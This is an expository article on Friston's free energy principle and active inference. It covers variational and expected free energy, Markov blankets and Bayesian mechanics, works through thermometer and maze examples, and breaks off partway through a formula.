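# Active inference and the free energy principle as a theory of agents and their environments

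## Surprise, generative models and variational free energy

The free energy principle is a mathematical claim about systems that stay distinct from their surroundings, such as cells, brains and animals. Such a system interacts with its surroundings only through its boundary. According to the principle, its internal states can still be described as a continually updated guess about what lies outside, and the guess improves as a quantity called variational free energy falls. Karl Friston, a neuroscientist at University College London, has developed the idea with many collaborators since the mid-2000s. Active inference, the theory of agents that grew out of it, holds that perception, learning and action all lower free energy. For example, someone who sees a low reading on a thermometer can conclude that the room is cold or turn on the heating, and in active inference both responses lower free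 energy.

The free energy principle is a claim about how one may describe a system that already persists, whereas active inference is a proposal about the mechanism. The principle's more careful advocates hedge even that claim. De Vries (2026), in *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents*, writes that persisting systems behave, under suitable assumptions, "as if" they minimised free energy. Millidge, Seth and Buckley (2021), in *A Mathematical Walkthrough and Discussion of the Free Energy Principle*, call active inference a process theory, meaning one that commits to particular models and inference procedures and so yields an algorithm that somebody can run or test. That algorithm could be wrong about the brain even if the principle held, and a robot that ran it well would prove nothing about cells. Writers use the terms loosely, though. *Design, Cups, and Blankets* (2026), a paper on product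 design, presents active inference as a corollary of the principle, which makes it sound as if accepting the principle means accepting active inference.

### A thermometer in a room

A generative model is a joint probability distribution over hidden causes and the observations they produce. It is called generative because one can produce fake data with it by drawing a cause and then drawing an observation given that cause.

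For example, an agent might have to infer whether a room is warm or cold using only a crude thermometer that reads "low" or "high". Before any reading, its model assigns a prior probability of 0.8 to the room being warm and 0.2 to it being cold. The likelihood of a "low" reading is 0.1 if the room is warm and 0.9 if it is cold. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood gives the joint distribution: 0.08 for warm and "low", 0.72 for warm and "high", 0.18 for cold and "low", and 0.02 for cold and "high".

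Now the thermometer reads "low". The total probability of that reading under the model is 0.08 + 0.18 = 0.26. The surprisal of an observation is the negative logarithm of its probability, −ln p(o), here 1.347 nats (the unit of information for natural logarithms). Statisticians call p(o) the model evidence, and a low surprisal means the model predicted its data well.

Surprisal measures how improbable a reading is under an agent's model, not how surprised the agent feels, so the same reading can have a different surprisal for different agents. Suppose another agent uses the same thermometer in a cold store and has the opposite prior, 0.8 for cold. For that agent, a "low" reading has probability 0.74 and a surprisal of 0.301, less than a quarter of its surprisal for the first agent.

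Bayes' rule gives the exact posterior, which is what the first agent should now believe. The probability of warm is 0.08 / 0.26, or about 0.308, and the probability of cold is about 0.692. This calculation is easy with two possible causes but quickly becomes harder with more, because the evidence p(o) is a sum with one term for every possible combination of causes. Twenty causes that can each be on or off give more than a million terms, and with continuous causes the sum becomes an integral that often has no usable solution. The practical alternative is to start with a manageable distribution q over the causes, treat it as the agent's current belief, and improve it step by step.

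### The bound

Improving q requires a measure of how far it is from where it ought to be. The usual one is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

KL(q || p) = Σ q(s) ln [ q(s) / p(s) ]

The sum runs over the hidden causes s. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. This follows because ln x is never greater than x − 1, so Σ q ln(p/q) is never greater than Σ q(p/q − 1), which is zero because both distributions add up to one. The divergence changes when the two distributions swap places, so it is not a distance in the ordinary sense. For the thermometer agent, the KL divergence is 0.566 nats from the posterior to the prior and 0.516 nats from the prior to the posterior.

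There is an obvious snag. To measure how far q is from the posterior, the agent would need the posterior, and the posterior is what it cannot compute. Variational free energy avoids this by putting the joint distribution, which the agent does have, in the posterior's place:

F = Σ q(s) ln [ q(s) / p(o, s) ]

By the product rule, p(o, s) equals p(s | o) p(o). Put that into the formula, and the term in p(o) comes out of the sum because it does not depend on s:

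F = KL(q || p(s | o)) − ln p(o)

So F is the surprisal plus a quantity that is never negative, which makes it an upper bound on surprisal. The two are equal exactly when q is the posterior. Because the surprisal does not depend on q, any change to q that lowers F brings q closer to the posterior by the same amount. The agent can therefore do approximate Bayesian inference by lowering F, without computing the evidence or the posterior. Machine learning researchers do the same thing by maximizing −F, which they call the evidence lower bound.

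One can also split the joint distribution the other way, as p(o | s) p(s):

F = KL(q || p(s)) − Σ q(s) ln p(o | s)

The KL term is now the divergence of the updated beliefs from the prior, called complexity. The sum that follows it is accuracy, the expected log probability of the observation under the agent's beliefs. Free energy is complexity minus accuracy, so it is low when the beliefs explain the observation well and stay close to the prior. De Vries interprets complexity as a penalty for forgetting, because every departure from the prior discards something learned from earlier experience. In active inference this loss can be harmful, since the prior may contain knowledge the agent needs to survive.

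The name "free energy" comes from a third way of writing F, as an expected energy minus an entropy, which is the form free energy takes in physics. The resemblance is only formal, and Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022) say plainly in *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* that F is not the free energy of statistical mechanics, because its entropy is that of the agent's beliefs about the world, not of the matter the agent is made of.

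### Perception and action in numbers

Here is the thermometer agent in four situations, with every figure in nats and rounded to three places.

| Reading | Belief that the room is warm | Complexity | Accuracy | Free energy | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | 0.8 (the prior) | 0 | −1.863 | 1.863 | 1.347 |
| low | 0.308 (the posterior) | 0.566 | −0.781 | 1.347 | 1.347 |
| high | 0.308 (not yet revised) | 0.566 | −1.627 | 2.192 | 0.301 |
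| high | 0.973 (the new posterior) | 0.136 | −0.165 | 0.301 | 0.301 |

If the agent ignores the "low" reading and stays at its prior, complexity is zero, but its beliefs explain the reading badly and F is 1.863. Moving to the posterior raises complexity by 0.566 and accuracy by 1.082, so F falls to 1.347. This update is perception, and it can't lower F any further because 1.347 is the surprisal of the reading, and no belief can take F below that.

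Perception can reduce the free energy F only until it equals the surprisal of the current reading. To reduce F further, the agent has to act to get a less surprising reading. Suppose it turns on the heating, the room warms up and the thermometer changes to "high". The model gives "high" a probability of 0.74, so the surprisal is 0.301, and F is also 0.301 once the agent has revised its beliefs.

In the row with 2.192, the agent has just concluded, correctly, that the room is probably cold. It doesn't expect a "high" reading, so when the heating works, its free energy rises before it falls. If the agent had still assigned probability 0.8 to a warm room, the same change of reading would have lowered F from 1.863 to 0.545. Whether heating the room looks like a good move therefore depends on which beliefs are used to score it. An agent that fully updated its beliefs and only lowered F from moment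 to moment would have no reason here to turn on the heating. Active inference deals with this by scoring plans with a separate quantity, expected free energy, which explicitly includes the agent's preferred outcomes.

The example also favors the theory by making warmth both what the agent expects and what it wants. The cold-store agent, with the same equations and the opposite prior, would find a "high" reading surprising and would do better to open a window.

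### The boundary

All this assumes that the agent is separate from the room. Friston uses a Markov blanket to separate the two. This is a set of states that, once known, makes the inside and outside of a system statistically independent. The term comes from Bayesian networks, which are graphs showing which variables depend on which others. In such a graph, a variable's blanket consists of its parents (the variables that influence it), its children (the variables it influences) and its children's other parents.

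Friston (2013), in *Life as we know it*, splits the blanket in two and so sorts the states of the world into four kinds:

- External states lie outside the system. In the example, this is the temperature of the room.
- Sensory states are the part of the blanket that external states influence and internal states do not. This is the thermometer reading.
- Internal states lie behind the blanket. This is whatever in the agent encodes its belief, 0.8 or 0.308.
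- Active states are the part of the blanket that internal states influence and external states do not. This is the position of the heating switch.

The temperature changes the reading, which changes the belief, which changes the switch, which in turn changes the temperature.

The agent's beliefs and the temperature of the room are independent given the blanket, which means that someone who already knows the reading and the switch would learn nothing more about the beliefs from the temperature. Over a winter the beliefs and the temperature will still correlate closely, as they must for the beliefs to be useful. Friston and colleagues point out that if inside and outside were independent outright, they would be two separate systems with nothing to do with each other. The conditional independence also doesn't follow automatically from the temperature having no direct effect on the beliefs. Deriving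 it requires a proof that rests on further assumptions.

Friston's biological example is the cell. Its surface membrane supplies the sensory states, the protein filaments just beneath supply the active ones, and the chemistry further in makes up the internal ones. A candle flame, on the same account, has no Markov blanket, because gas streaming off its surface destroys any pattern of molecular interactions almost at once. This is slightly awkward, because a flame keeps its shape for as long as there is wax to burn. On this definition, then, keeping a shape is not enough to make something a system with an inside.

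### From the brain to every "thing"

The theory began as an account of the brain. In *A free energy principle for the brain*, Friston, Kilner and Harrison (2006) recast the nineteenth-century scientist Hermann von Helmholtz's ideas about perception in the terms of modern statistics. They used free energy to measure the difference between the distribution of the environmental quantities acting on a system and the distribution encoded by the system's configuration. A system could reduce this difference through action, by sampling the environment differently, or through perception, by changing the distribution it encodes.

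By 2010, as Millidge and colleagues retell it, Friston was arguing from entropy that brains should minimise free energy. A living thing keeps itself within a narrow range of states despite a general drift towards disorder. In probabilistic terms, it keeps the entropy of its states low, and entropy is average surprisal. A brain cannot compute surprisal directly, but it can compute free energy, which is an upper bound on surprisal. On this argument, brains therefore keep themselves in order by minimising free energy. Millidge and colleagues call this phase of the theory intuitive and heuristic, which seems fair, because the argument explains why minimising free energy would be useful to a brain but does not settle how anyone would establish that brains do it.

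In *Life as we know it*, Friston described the existing argument (systems that fail to minimise free energy cannot go on existing, therefore living systems minimise it) as "somewhat tautological" and reversed it. He argued instead that any system that exists and has a Markov blanket will *appear* to minimise free energy and to infer the causes of its sensations. He supported this with what he called a heuristic proof and with a simulated primordial soup of small subsystems that influence one another only at short range. He no longer assumed a brain, only a Markov blanket and ergodicity, the condition that the share of time a system spends in each of its states settles down in the long run. From these premises he concluded that life, or at least biological self-organisation, was close to inevitable. The word "appear" is important because a system can look as if it were inferring something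 without containing any mechanism for inference.

Six years later, Friston (2019) dropped life from the premises as well. *A free energy principle for a particular physics* attempts, "in a tongue in cheek way", a theory of every "thing" that can be told apart from other things. A thing is whatever has a Markov blanket, and its states are made up of the blankets of smaller things, which in turn contain smaller things. Friston illustrates this by zooming in from a solar system to a planet, a city, its commuters, their brains and the cells of those brains, with a blanket at each level. He tries to recover quantum, statistical and classical mechanics as special cases, and adds a "Bayesian mechanics" for things whose insides affect how they behave. In a footnote, he concedes that the monograph is long and over-inclusive and borrows from fields in which he is no expert.

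By 2022 the shift was complete enough that Friston and colleagues described it as reversing the usual question in biology. They asked "if things exist, what must they do?" rather than what things must do in order to exist, as in other theories.

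## The claim that whatever persists infers its surroundings

Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and colleagues (2022), in *On Bayesian Mechanics*, hold that anything that keeps its structure over time must encode a statistical model of its environment. Their argument combines assumptions about physics, theorems that are mostly standard, and one definition, under which the physical process counts as inference.

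### Random motion with a steady distribution

The derivation starts from an equation for how a system changes over time:

dx/dt = f(x) + ω

Here x lists all the variables of both the thing and its surroundings. The flow f gives the direction and speed at which the system moves from each state when nothing disturbs it, and ω is random noise. Da Costa (2023), in *Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience*, describes the flow as a summary of what we know about the system and the noise as a summary of what we don't. Physicists call this a Langevin equation. In *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple*, Friston and colleagues choose it because quantum, statistical and classical mechanics can all start from it. The equation assumes that the flow does not change over time and that the noise varies much faster than the states do, so that its successive values are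 independent and normally distributed.

The noise makes any single path unpredictable, but the Fokker–Planck equation describes how the probability of finding the system in each state changes over time. Proponents assume that these probabilities settle into the same steady distribution p(x) from any starting point, even though the system itself keeps moving. Friston and colleagues argue that talk of "things" requires this assumption. A Markov blanket is a property of a probability distribution, so if the distribution kept changing, the thing inside the blanket might exist only for an instant. Millidge and colleagues say outright that the steady distribution is an axiom, and that the theory does not address whether a particular system has one or how the system reached it. They liken it to a phenotype, a recognisable pattern of states that lasts for some time.

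In the thermometer example, surprisal measured how improbable a reading was under the agent's model. Here it is −ln p(x), which measures how improbable a whole state is under the system's own long-run statistics. p(x) takes over the role of the generative model, so there is no need to put a model inside the agent.

Given a steady distribution, the flow has to take a particular form, the Helmholtz decomposition:

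f(x) = −Γ∇S(x) + Q∇S(x) − Λ(x)

S is the surprisal and ∇S is its gradient, which points in the direction of steepest increase. Γ is half the covariance of the noise, and the term containing it moves the system toward lower surprisal. Q is an antisymmetric matrix, so Q∇S is perpendicular to the gradient, and this term moves the system along contours of equal surprisal. Λ is a correction that is zero when Q is the same everywhere.

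This form requires no further assumption about the system except some smoothness. *Bayesian Mechanics for Stationary Processes* (Da Costa, Friston and colleagues, 2021) proves that a distribution is steady exactly when the flow has this form. The idea of the proof is that noise spreads probability from likely states to unlikely ones, so part of the flow, the descent, has to cancel the spreading for the distribution to stay the same. The rest of the flow, the circulation, must move probability around without letting it build up anywhere. Run backwards in time, the descent and its noise would look statistically the same, but the circulation, which makes a steady state a nonequilibrium one, would reverse direction.

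So far the result applies to anything with a steady distribution and does not involve inference. Unsurprisingly, such a system drifts on average towards the states it usually occupies.

### Three coupled variables

Inference needs an inside and an outside. The smallest case has an external variable e, a blanket variable b and an internal variable m. In an example from Da Costa and colleagues, all three follow a joint normal distribution centred on zero. Leaving out a constant, its surprisal is

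S = e² + b² + m² + eb + bm

No term multiplies e by m, so b is a Markov blanket. When b is unknown, the correlation between e and m is 1/3.

The simplest motion that keeps this distribution steady has no circulation. With noise of unit strength acting independently on each variable, the flow is:

- de/dt = −(e + b/2)
- db/dt = −(b + e/2 + m/2)
- dm/dt = −(m + b/2)

The internal and external variables influence each other only through b. Both drift towards −b/2, and both affect b in turn. If b is 2, for example, the internal variable's most likely value, m, is −1, and the external variable, e, also averages −1, with a variance of 1/2. For every value of b, when the internal variable is at m, e has a normal distribution with mean m and variance 1/2. Da Costa and colleagues call the function from the expected internal state to the expected external state a synchronisation map. In the theory's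 terms, m encodes the belief that e is about m, give or take 0.7.

"Belief" means only this here. Ramstead and colleagues stress that they always use the word for a probability distribution, never in the everyday sense of a proposition that could be true or false. An observer could not tell from m alone which belief it encodes, and would have to know the joint distribution of all three variables. If the coupling between b and m had the opposite sign, for example, an internal value of 1 would encode the belief that e is about −1.

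The map doesn't always exist. If the link between b and m is cut, the most likely internal value is zero whatever happens outside, so m can't represent anything. With more variables, the condition is that any two blanket states with the same most likely internal state must also have the same expected external state. The internal states can lose detail that arrives at the blanket, as the visual system loses much of what reaches the retina, but not detail that changes the expected external state. Da Costa and colleagues show that this condition is easy to meet. It holds with probability one if the couplings between the blanket and internal states are random and the internal states have at least as many dimensions as the blanket. Friston and colleagues add a related limit in a footnote, which is that the argument applies directly only to things with more internal states, and more active states,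 than sensory ones.

### From belief to free energy

For the belief that m encodes, with the surprisal now that of b and m together, variational free energy comes to

F = 2(m + b/2)² + b²/2

again leaving out a constant. When b is 2, F is lowest at m = −1, where it equals 2 and the encoded belief is the exact posterior. At m = 0 it is 4. One of the two extra nats is the KL divergence, and the other is the additional surprisal of finding m at 0 when b is 2. The slope of F with respect to m is 4(m + b/2), so the drift of m, which is −(m + b/2), descends free energy at a quarter of the slope. The variable moves as a program for variational inference would move it, although it contains no program.

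Friston and colleagues' argument for the general case involves less arithmetic. Because of the blanket, external states don't appear in the equations for internal and active states, so the flow of these states depends only on the surprisal of the thing's own states. Friston and colleagues then define a belief "stipulatively" as the true distribution of external states given sensory states, and treat the most likely internal state as its parameters. Since the belief equals the posterior by definition, the KL divergence between them is zero and free energy (F) equals surprisal (S). F can therefore replace S in the equations, which means that internal and active states that descend surprisal also descend free energy.

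Friston and colleagues themselves ask whether the talk of inference in this last step is just "teleological window-dressing". A statistician who lowers free energy is reducing the KL divergence, but here that divergence is zero from the start, so lowering free energy only lowers the surprisal. Their reply is that the most likely paths of internal and active states are also the solution to a Bayesian filter, a standard engineering method for tracking hidden quantities from noisy signals. This shows that two sets of equations match, and the phrase "appears to infer" means little more than that.

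The words "most likely" matter because the internal variable encodes the correct belief only when averaged over many occasions with the same b. In the three-variable example, noise scatters m around −b/2, so the belief it encodes at any one moment differs from the posterior by half a nat on average. A fixed belief that ignored b and used the long-run distribution of e would differ by only 0.3 nats. Da Costa and colleagues compare this averaging with the way neuroscientists average neural responses over repeated presentations of a stimulus.

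The account extends to action when the blanket has separate sensory and active parts. The expected active state, given the sensory state, also minimises free energy, and in the linear case this amounts to steering the system back to a set point. Da Costa and colleagues simulated six variables (two external, one sensory, one active and two internal), starting from an improbable sensory value. When the active variable rose, the sensory one fell, and vice versa, in oscillations that died away towards zero. They relate this to proportional-integral-derivative control, a method which, with its simpler variant, runs more than 90 per cent of engineered controllers. Free energy did not fall steadily, because the circulating flow at first carried the active variable away from its best value, but this flow also brought the system back to its steady state sooner.

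The argument works equally well in reverse. Because e and m play identical roles in the three-variable example, the outside encodes a belief about the inside just as the inside does about the outside. Friston and colleagues accept that this holds for the steady-state argument in general. If the labels are swapped, the same mathematics describes the environment as tracking the organism.

### Paths instead of a steady state

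Proponents have since found a way to do without the steady distribution. One reason to do so is that a Markov blanket in that distribution is a weaker boundary than it looks, because inside and outside can still influence each other directly. Da Costa and colleagues take the same three variables and add a circulation through which e and m, the variables on either side of the boundary, do this. The steady distribution, including its Markov blanket, stays the same.

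An absence of direct influence does not by itself imply a blanket either. To derive one, Friston and colleagues have to rule out cases in which non-zero terms happen to cancel, and restrict how the circulation couples the states. In the 2023 thesis, Da Costa concludes that boundaries should be defined over whole trajectories. The older results may often survive this change. According to what Da Costa calls the sparse coupling conjecture, a blanket over paths implies a blanket over states in any system with enough dimensions and nonlinearity, but so far there are only partial proofs.

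In *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* (2022), Friston, Da Costa and colleagues rebuild the argument on paths. They keep the Langevin equation but do not assume a steady distribution. Instead, they assign a probability to each path the system might follow. Once the starting point is fixed, the only uncertainty about a path comes from the noise, whose statistics do not change. The surprisal of a path, which physicists call its action, therefore measures how far the system's motion departs from its flow along the path, relative to the strength of the noise. The most likely path, the "path of least action", is the one the system would follow without noise.

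Friston and colleagues treat a whole path as if it were a single state by using generalised coordinates, which list the position, velocity, acceleration and higher derivatives of every variable at one moment. Like the coefficients of a Taylor series, these determine the path over a short interval. The method requires smooth noise, whereas the steady-state version uses jagged noise. They think smooth noise suits biology better because the fluctuations that reach an organism come from other systems with dynamics of their own. The expansion is exact when the flow is linear, but otherwise it is accurate only for short times.

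The boundary now follows from the pattern of influences. Suppose that inside and outside influence each other only through sensory and active states, as in the thermometer example, and that the noise on each kind of state is independent. Then the internal path is independent of the external path, given the path of the blanket, and the conditions on circulation are no longer needed. Each blanket path has one most likely internal path. If different blanket paths always have different most likely internal paths, the most likely internal path identifies the blanket path and therefore a distribution over external paths. It then encodes a belief about how the surroundings are moving as well as where they are, and the free energy argument applies as before.

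The claim depends heavily on that "if". A precise condition exists for linear flows. For nonlinear flows, Friston and colleagues observe that many maps between spaces of paths have the required property, which is reason for optimism but not proof. They also still assume that the flow does not change during the period they study.

This version can cover things that never settle into a steady distribution, such as a growing embryo, if their laws of motion stay the same for long enough. But the steady state was also the link between the mathematics and persistence. A system that meets the new conditions for ten seconds and then falls apart seems to count as a thing, and to infer its surroundings, for those ten seconds.

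Ramstead and colleagues group all these versions under the name "Bayesian mechanics". It covers any system with two linked descriptions, one of internal states moving through a space of possible physical states and one of the beliefs they encode moving through a space of probability distributions. They call the path-based version path-tracking. For systems with a steady distribution, they use the term mode-matching when the most likely external state stays fixed and mode-tracking when it moves.

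Proponents of Bayesian mechanics compare it to classical mechanics. Kepler described the orbits of the planets, Newton's laws explained them, and the principle of stationary action explains why laws of that form hold. The free energy principle is supposed to play the same role for Bayesian mechanics that stationary action plays for Newton's laws.

### What proponents say follows about agents

A thing needs more than a blanket and a belief to be an agent. Friston and colleagues call things particles and sort them by what else they have. An inert particle has no active states, so nothing that happens inside it shows on the outside. Their example is the interior of a black hole. An active particle can affect its surroundings. They call an active particle conservative if it is large enough for the noise on its own states to average out. Its internal and active states then follow paths that minimise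 free energy. Some conservative particles behave much like a thermostat.

Conservative particles also look purposeful. Friston and colleagues show that the probability of a course of action depends on how closely the resulting sensations match those characteristic of the particle and how much they reveal about the outside. Expected free energy combines the two into one score. The environment does not look purposeful in the same way because it is still subject to noise, and this difference breaks the symmetry that let the environment infer the organism.

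Their best candidates for agents are "strange" particles, whose active states do not directly influence their internal states. Such a particle has to infer its own actions from what it senses, as it infers everything else. An observer sees a fish search for food, but on this account the fish believes that it is being propelled through the water in a way that fortunately brings food to its mouth, and its movements make that belief come true. In one of their simulations, an arm produces something like handwriting in the same way. Its internal states encode the belief that a series of locations is attracting its finger, and its active states supply the forces that move the finger as predicted.

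Only the blanket can be observed, so Friston and colleagues hold that one can say no more than that the inside "looks as if" it infers the outside. They add that the theory excludes panpsychism, the view that everything has a mind, because it supports claims only about active particles. But this means only that nobody could ever find evidence of inference in an inert particle, not that there is none.

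Ramstead and colleagues deny that the principle is a metaphysical statement about what things are. A system can minimise free energy without calculating it, just as a thrown ball follows a path of stationary action without calculating the path. Nor does the principle prescribe behaviour. Friston and colleagues remark that the principle of least action does not specify how to throw a ball. They concede that the free energy principle, as a piece of mathematics, is not falsifiable, although a particular generative model of a particular creature is. Some later writers have considerably weakened the claim that whatever persists must model its environment. *A Rosetta Stone Hypothesis for Neurophenomenology* (2024) says that internal states "can often be described as encoding beliefs".

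Da Costa and colleagues say that checking the argument on a real organism would require recording its internal states, boundary and surroundings together, testing whether the internal states and surroundings are independent given the boundary, and then testing whether a synchronisation map exists. In 2021 they called accounting for such data an outstanding challenge, and all their own demonstrations were simulations.

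## Active inference as an account of how agents choose

If the thermometer agent only lowered variational free energy from moment to moment, it would have no reason to turn on the heating after its "low" reading. Variational free energy scores beliefs against an observation the agent already has, while expected free energy scores plans by the observations they are likely to produce.

Active inference represents an agent's goal as prior preferences, a probability distribution that gives better outcomes higher probability. *Active inference and artificial reasoning* (2025) treats these preferences as prior beliefs and describes expected free energy as expected information gain with costs or constraints added. *What does the free energy principle tell us about the brain?* (2019) points out that this kind of planning is Bayesian decision theory in another notation if preferences and utilities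 coincide.

### Two ways to write one score

Take a plan π that reaches one step into the future. The agent predicts states q(s | π) and observations q(o | π), and it can work out the belief q(s | o, π) that it would hold after seeing o. Write c(o) for its preferences. The expected free energy of the plan is

G(π) = −Σ q(o | π) ln c(o) − Σ q(o | π) KL(q(s | o, π) || q(s | π))

The first term is the average surprisal of the outcomes under the agent's preferences, and it is low if the plan brings about what the agent prefers. The sum in the second term is the expected information gain, or how far the observation would move the agent's beliefs on average. This sum is subtracted, so informative plans get lower scores, which are better. For a longer plan, the agent adds up the scores of the steps.

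Bayes' rule gives a second reading. Because the plan affects the observation only through the state, q(s | o, π) / q(s | π) equals p(o | s) / q(o | π). Substituting this and regrouping the terms gives

G(π) = KL(q(o | π) || c(o)) + Σ q(s | π) H[p(o | s)]

The KL term is risk, the divergence of the predicted outcomes from the preferred ones. The other term is ambiguity, where H stands for entropy. It measures how unpredictable the observation would be even if the state were known. Da Costa, Tenka and colleagues (2024), in *Active Inference as a Model of Agency*, compare avoiding ambiguity to looking for lost keys under a streetlight, where one can at least tell whether they are there.

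The thermometer agent shows that the two interpretations agree. Suppose it prefers the readings it originally expected, "high" with probability 0.74 and "low" with probability 0.26. It now assigns a probability of 0.308 to the room being warm, and the heating is certain to warm the room before the next reading.

| Plan | Risk | Ambiguity | Preference cost | Information gain | Expected free energy |
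|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the heating off | 0.340 | 0.325 | 0.985 | 0.320 | 0.665 |
| Turn the heating on | 0.081 | 0.325 | 0.406 | 0 | 0.406 |

Risk plus ambiguity equals preference cost minus information gain. The agent is unsure about the room, so it would learn something by leaving the heating off, but not enough to outweigh the unwanted reading it would probably get. It therefore turns the heating on.

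The agreement is exact when the preferences concern observations. Many versions of the theory put them on hidden states instead, so that risk compares predicted states with preferred states. Champion, Bowman and colleagues show in *Reframing the Expected Free Energy* that this score is never lower than the other two if the preferences and predictions share the same likelihood. The scores are equal if every state produces its own distinct observation. If the thermometer agent prefers a warm room with probability 0.8, which implies its preference of 0.74 for "high", the scores become 0.891 and 0.548, and the agent still chooses the heating. Champion and colleagues leave open whether the two versions ever lead to different behaviour.

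The shared likelihood also limits what an agent may prefer. In an example from Champion and colleagues, a sensor reports each of two states correctly 60 per cent of the time, and the agent wants to see the first reading 80 per cent of the time. No mixture of the two states produces that reading more than 60 per cent of the time. Solving for the preferred states gives 2 and −1, which are not valid probabilities, so no set of preferred states corresponds to the agent's preferences. The agent can still plan with these preferences if it uses only the version for observations.

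### The planning loop

In discrete time, an active inference agent repeats five steps:

1. It infers the current state by lowering variational free energy, given its latest observation.
2. For each candidate sequence of actions, it runs its model forward to predict states and observations.
3. It scores each sequence by its expected free energy.
4. It converts the scores into probabilities, with q(π) proportional to exp(−G(π)), adds up the probabilities of all the plans that begin with the same action, and acts.
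5. It receives a new observation, updates its beliefs and starts again.

In the fourth step, the agent can take the most probable action or draw one at random according to the probabilities. Da Costa and colleagues recommend drawing at random for modelling behavioural data. The thermometer agent turns on the heating with probability 0.56 if it draws at random, and always does so if it takes the most probable action.

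If the agent is also unsure of its model's parameters, the score gains a third term, novelty, which favours plans whose observations would reveal those parameters. The main practical difficulty is the number of plans, since four possible actions at each of ten steps already give more than a million sequences. *Sophisticated Inference* (2020) reduces the work by following only branches that the agent considers probable enough. It also replaces the basic loop's fixed lists of actions with plans in which the agent predicts how its beliefs will change and lets later actions depend on them.

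### Food and a cue

Suppose food is equally likely to be in either of two arms of a maze. The agent has two steps and must stay in the first arm it enters, but it can use the first step to visit a cue that shows where the food is. Its preferences are 0.8 for food, 0.15 for the neutral outcome it gets at the cue, and 0.05 for an empty arm. It has no preference about which way the cue points.

| Plan | Cost of step 1 | Cost of step 2 | Total cost | Information gain | Expected free energy |
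|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess an arm at once | 1.61 | 1.61 | 3.22 | 0.69 | 2.53 |
| Consult the cue, then enter the arm it shows | 1.90 | 0.22 | 2.12 | 0.69 | 1.43 |

An agent that guesses has an even chance of spending two steps with food or two steps without it. Consulting the cue takes a step but makes the food certain. Consulting the cue therefore scores 1.10 nats better than guessing, so when the agent converts the scores into probabilities, it is three times as likely to consult the cue as to guess.

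The cue wins because it reveals the location of the food while the agent can still use that information. Entering an arm reveals the location just as surely, so both plans gain ln 2, or 0.69 nats, and the information term cancels out. Without that term, the cue wins by the same margin, at 2.12 against 3.22. In this maze, the cue wins whenever the agent prefers a neutral outcome to an empty arm.

Consulting the cue is better only if the agent can then go to whichever arm the cue shows. An agent that could consider only fixed lists of actions would have to compare guessing with "consult the cue, then go left". The second plan scores 3.51 nats, where lower is better, because going left still finds food only half the time. Guessing is better by 0.29 nats, and the information term doesn't change this because it is still equal for the two plans.

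Wei (2024), in *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs*, makes this point in general for partially observable Markov decision processes (POMDPs), the standard model of decisions about a world whose state the agent can't see directly. An optimal planner in such a world already values information, because it takes into account that it will update its beliefs and act on them. A planner that ignores its future updates undervalues information. Standard expected free energy also ignores them, but compensates by adding information gain to the score.

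Wei also derives an upper limit on how much each planner can lose relative to the optimal one, and the limit is lower with the information term than without it. This doesn't prove that the term improves performance, because the planner with the lower limit could still lose more. The proof also assumes an information gain of at least 2 nats at every step, far more than in the food example.

Da Costa and colleagues use a similar maze to contrast active inference with reward maximisation. One arm pays $1,000 per step and the other costs $1,000 per step, and the agent may change arms after the first step. Their reward maximiser looks only one step ahead, so it values every first move at zero on average and picks one at random, whereas the active inference agent goes to the cue. A reward maximiser that planned both steps and expected to learn from the first would value both the cue and a guess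 at $1,000 on average, and waiting at zero. The remaining difference is that the active inference agent avoids the gamble because of its risk term.

When an agent already plans with belief updates, as in *Sophisticated Inference*, the information term makes it seek information for its own sake. Suppose the agent in the food example knows where the food is, and the cue is replaced by a die under a cup. Going straight to the food scores 0.45. Looking at the die first scores 2.12 before subtracting the information gain of ln 6, or 1.79 nats, and 0.33 after. The agent chooses the plan with the lower score, so it looks at the die first, although the result is of no use to it.

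*Active Inference and Epistemic Value in Graphical Models* (2021) reports this kind of behaviour in a simulated maze where the agent could not use the cue's information. An agent that minimised expected free energy visited the cue anyway, while one that used a constrained Bethe free energy instead had no preference either way.

Wei concludes that a designer has to make the preferences strong enough to outweigh such distractions. For example, if the preferences were squared and rescaled to add up to one, only a die with 29 or more faces could distract the agent. Wei also notes that the agent tries to match a distribution rather than to get the best outcome. If it could choose between certain food and a draw that gives food, a neutral outcome or nothing with probabilities 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05, it would take the draw, because the draw scores zero and certain food scores 0.22, and lower is better.

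### A derivation from deterministic agents

The information term would be easier to defend if it followed from something more basic. Da Costa and colleagues derive the whole of expected free energy from an assumption about physics. They call an agent precise if the full path of its environment completely determines what the agent observes and does. They argue that people are precise agents because they are large enough to obey classical mechanics. They also assume that the possible paths are countable.

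Let h be the agent's history so far, a its future actions, s the path of the environment and o the path of its observations. The product rule of probability gives

−ln P(a | h) = E[ln P(s | a, h) − ln P(s, o | h)] + E[ln P(o | s, a, h) − ln P(a | s, o, h)]

where E is an average over the paths that could follow the actions a. If the agent is precise, s fixes both o and a, so the two probabilities in the last bracket are 1 and their logarithms are zero. The first bracket remains. Da Costa and colleagues interpret P(s, o | a, h) as the agent's predictions and P(s, o | h) as its preferences, which makes this bracket the expected free energy. The lower it is, the more probable the course of action.

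The algebra is sound, but "preferences" here means P(s, o | h), the distribution of what will happen given everything the agent is likely to do. In this sense, someone who always loses at cards prefers to lose. The result holds for any precise agent, however well it chooses, so Da Costa and colleagues can say that any reinforcement learning agent that meets their assumptions behaves like an active inference agent with some set of preferences. To build an agent that pursues a goal, a designer replaces P(s, o | h) with a distribution of desirable outcomes, but the derivation does not show that an agent ought to choose by the resulting score.

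The same assumption also makes the ambiguity term zero, because if the path of the environment fixes the observations, they have no remaining entropy. According to Champion and colleagues, Friston and other proponents accept that the term is redundant for such systems, but keep it in applications so that agents seek out unambiguous situations. The term is therefore included for practical reasons in exactly the cases where it makes a difference. Wei adds that nobody has established whether real environments satisfy the precise-agent assumption.

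### The dispute over the formula's origin

Proponents originally gave a shorter argument. If an agent minimises free energy in everything it does, it must expect its plans to minimise free energy in the future. Future observations are uncertain, so the agent must average over them, which gives expected free energy.

Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, show that the last step does not follow. They take variational free energy, apply it to a future time and average over the predicted observations. They call the result the free energy of the future. With c(o, s) for a model of the world biased towards the agent's preferences, the two quantities are

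Free energy of the future = Σ q(o, s | π) [ln q(s | o, π) − ln c(o, s)]

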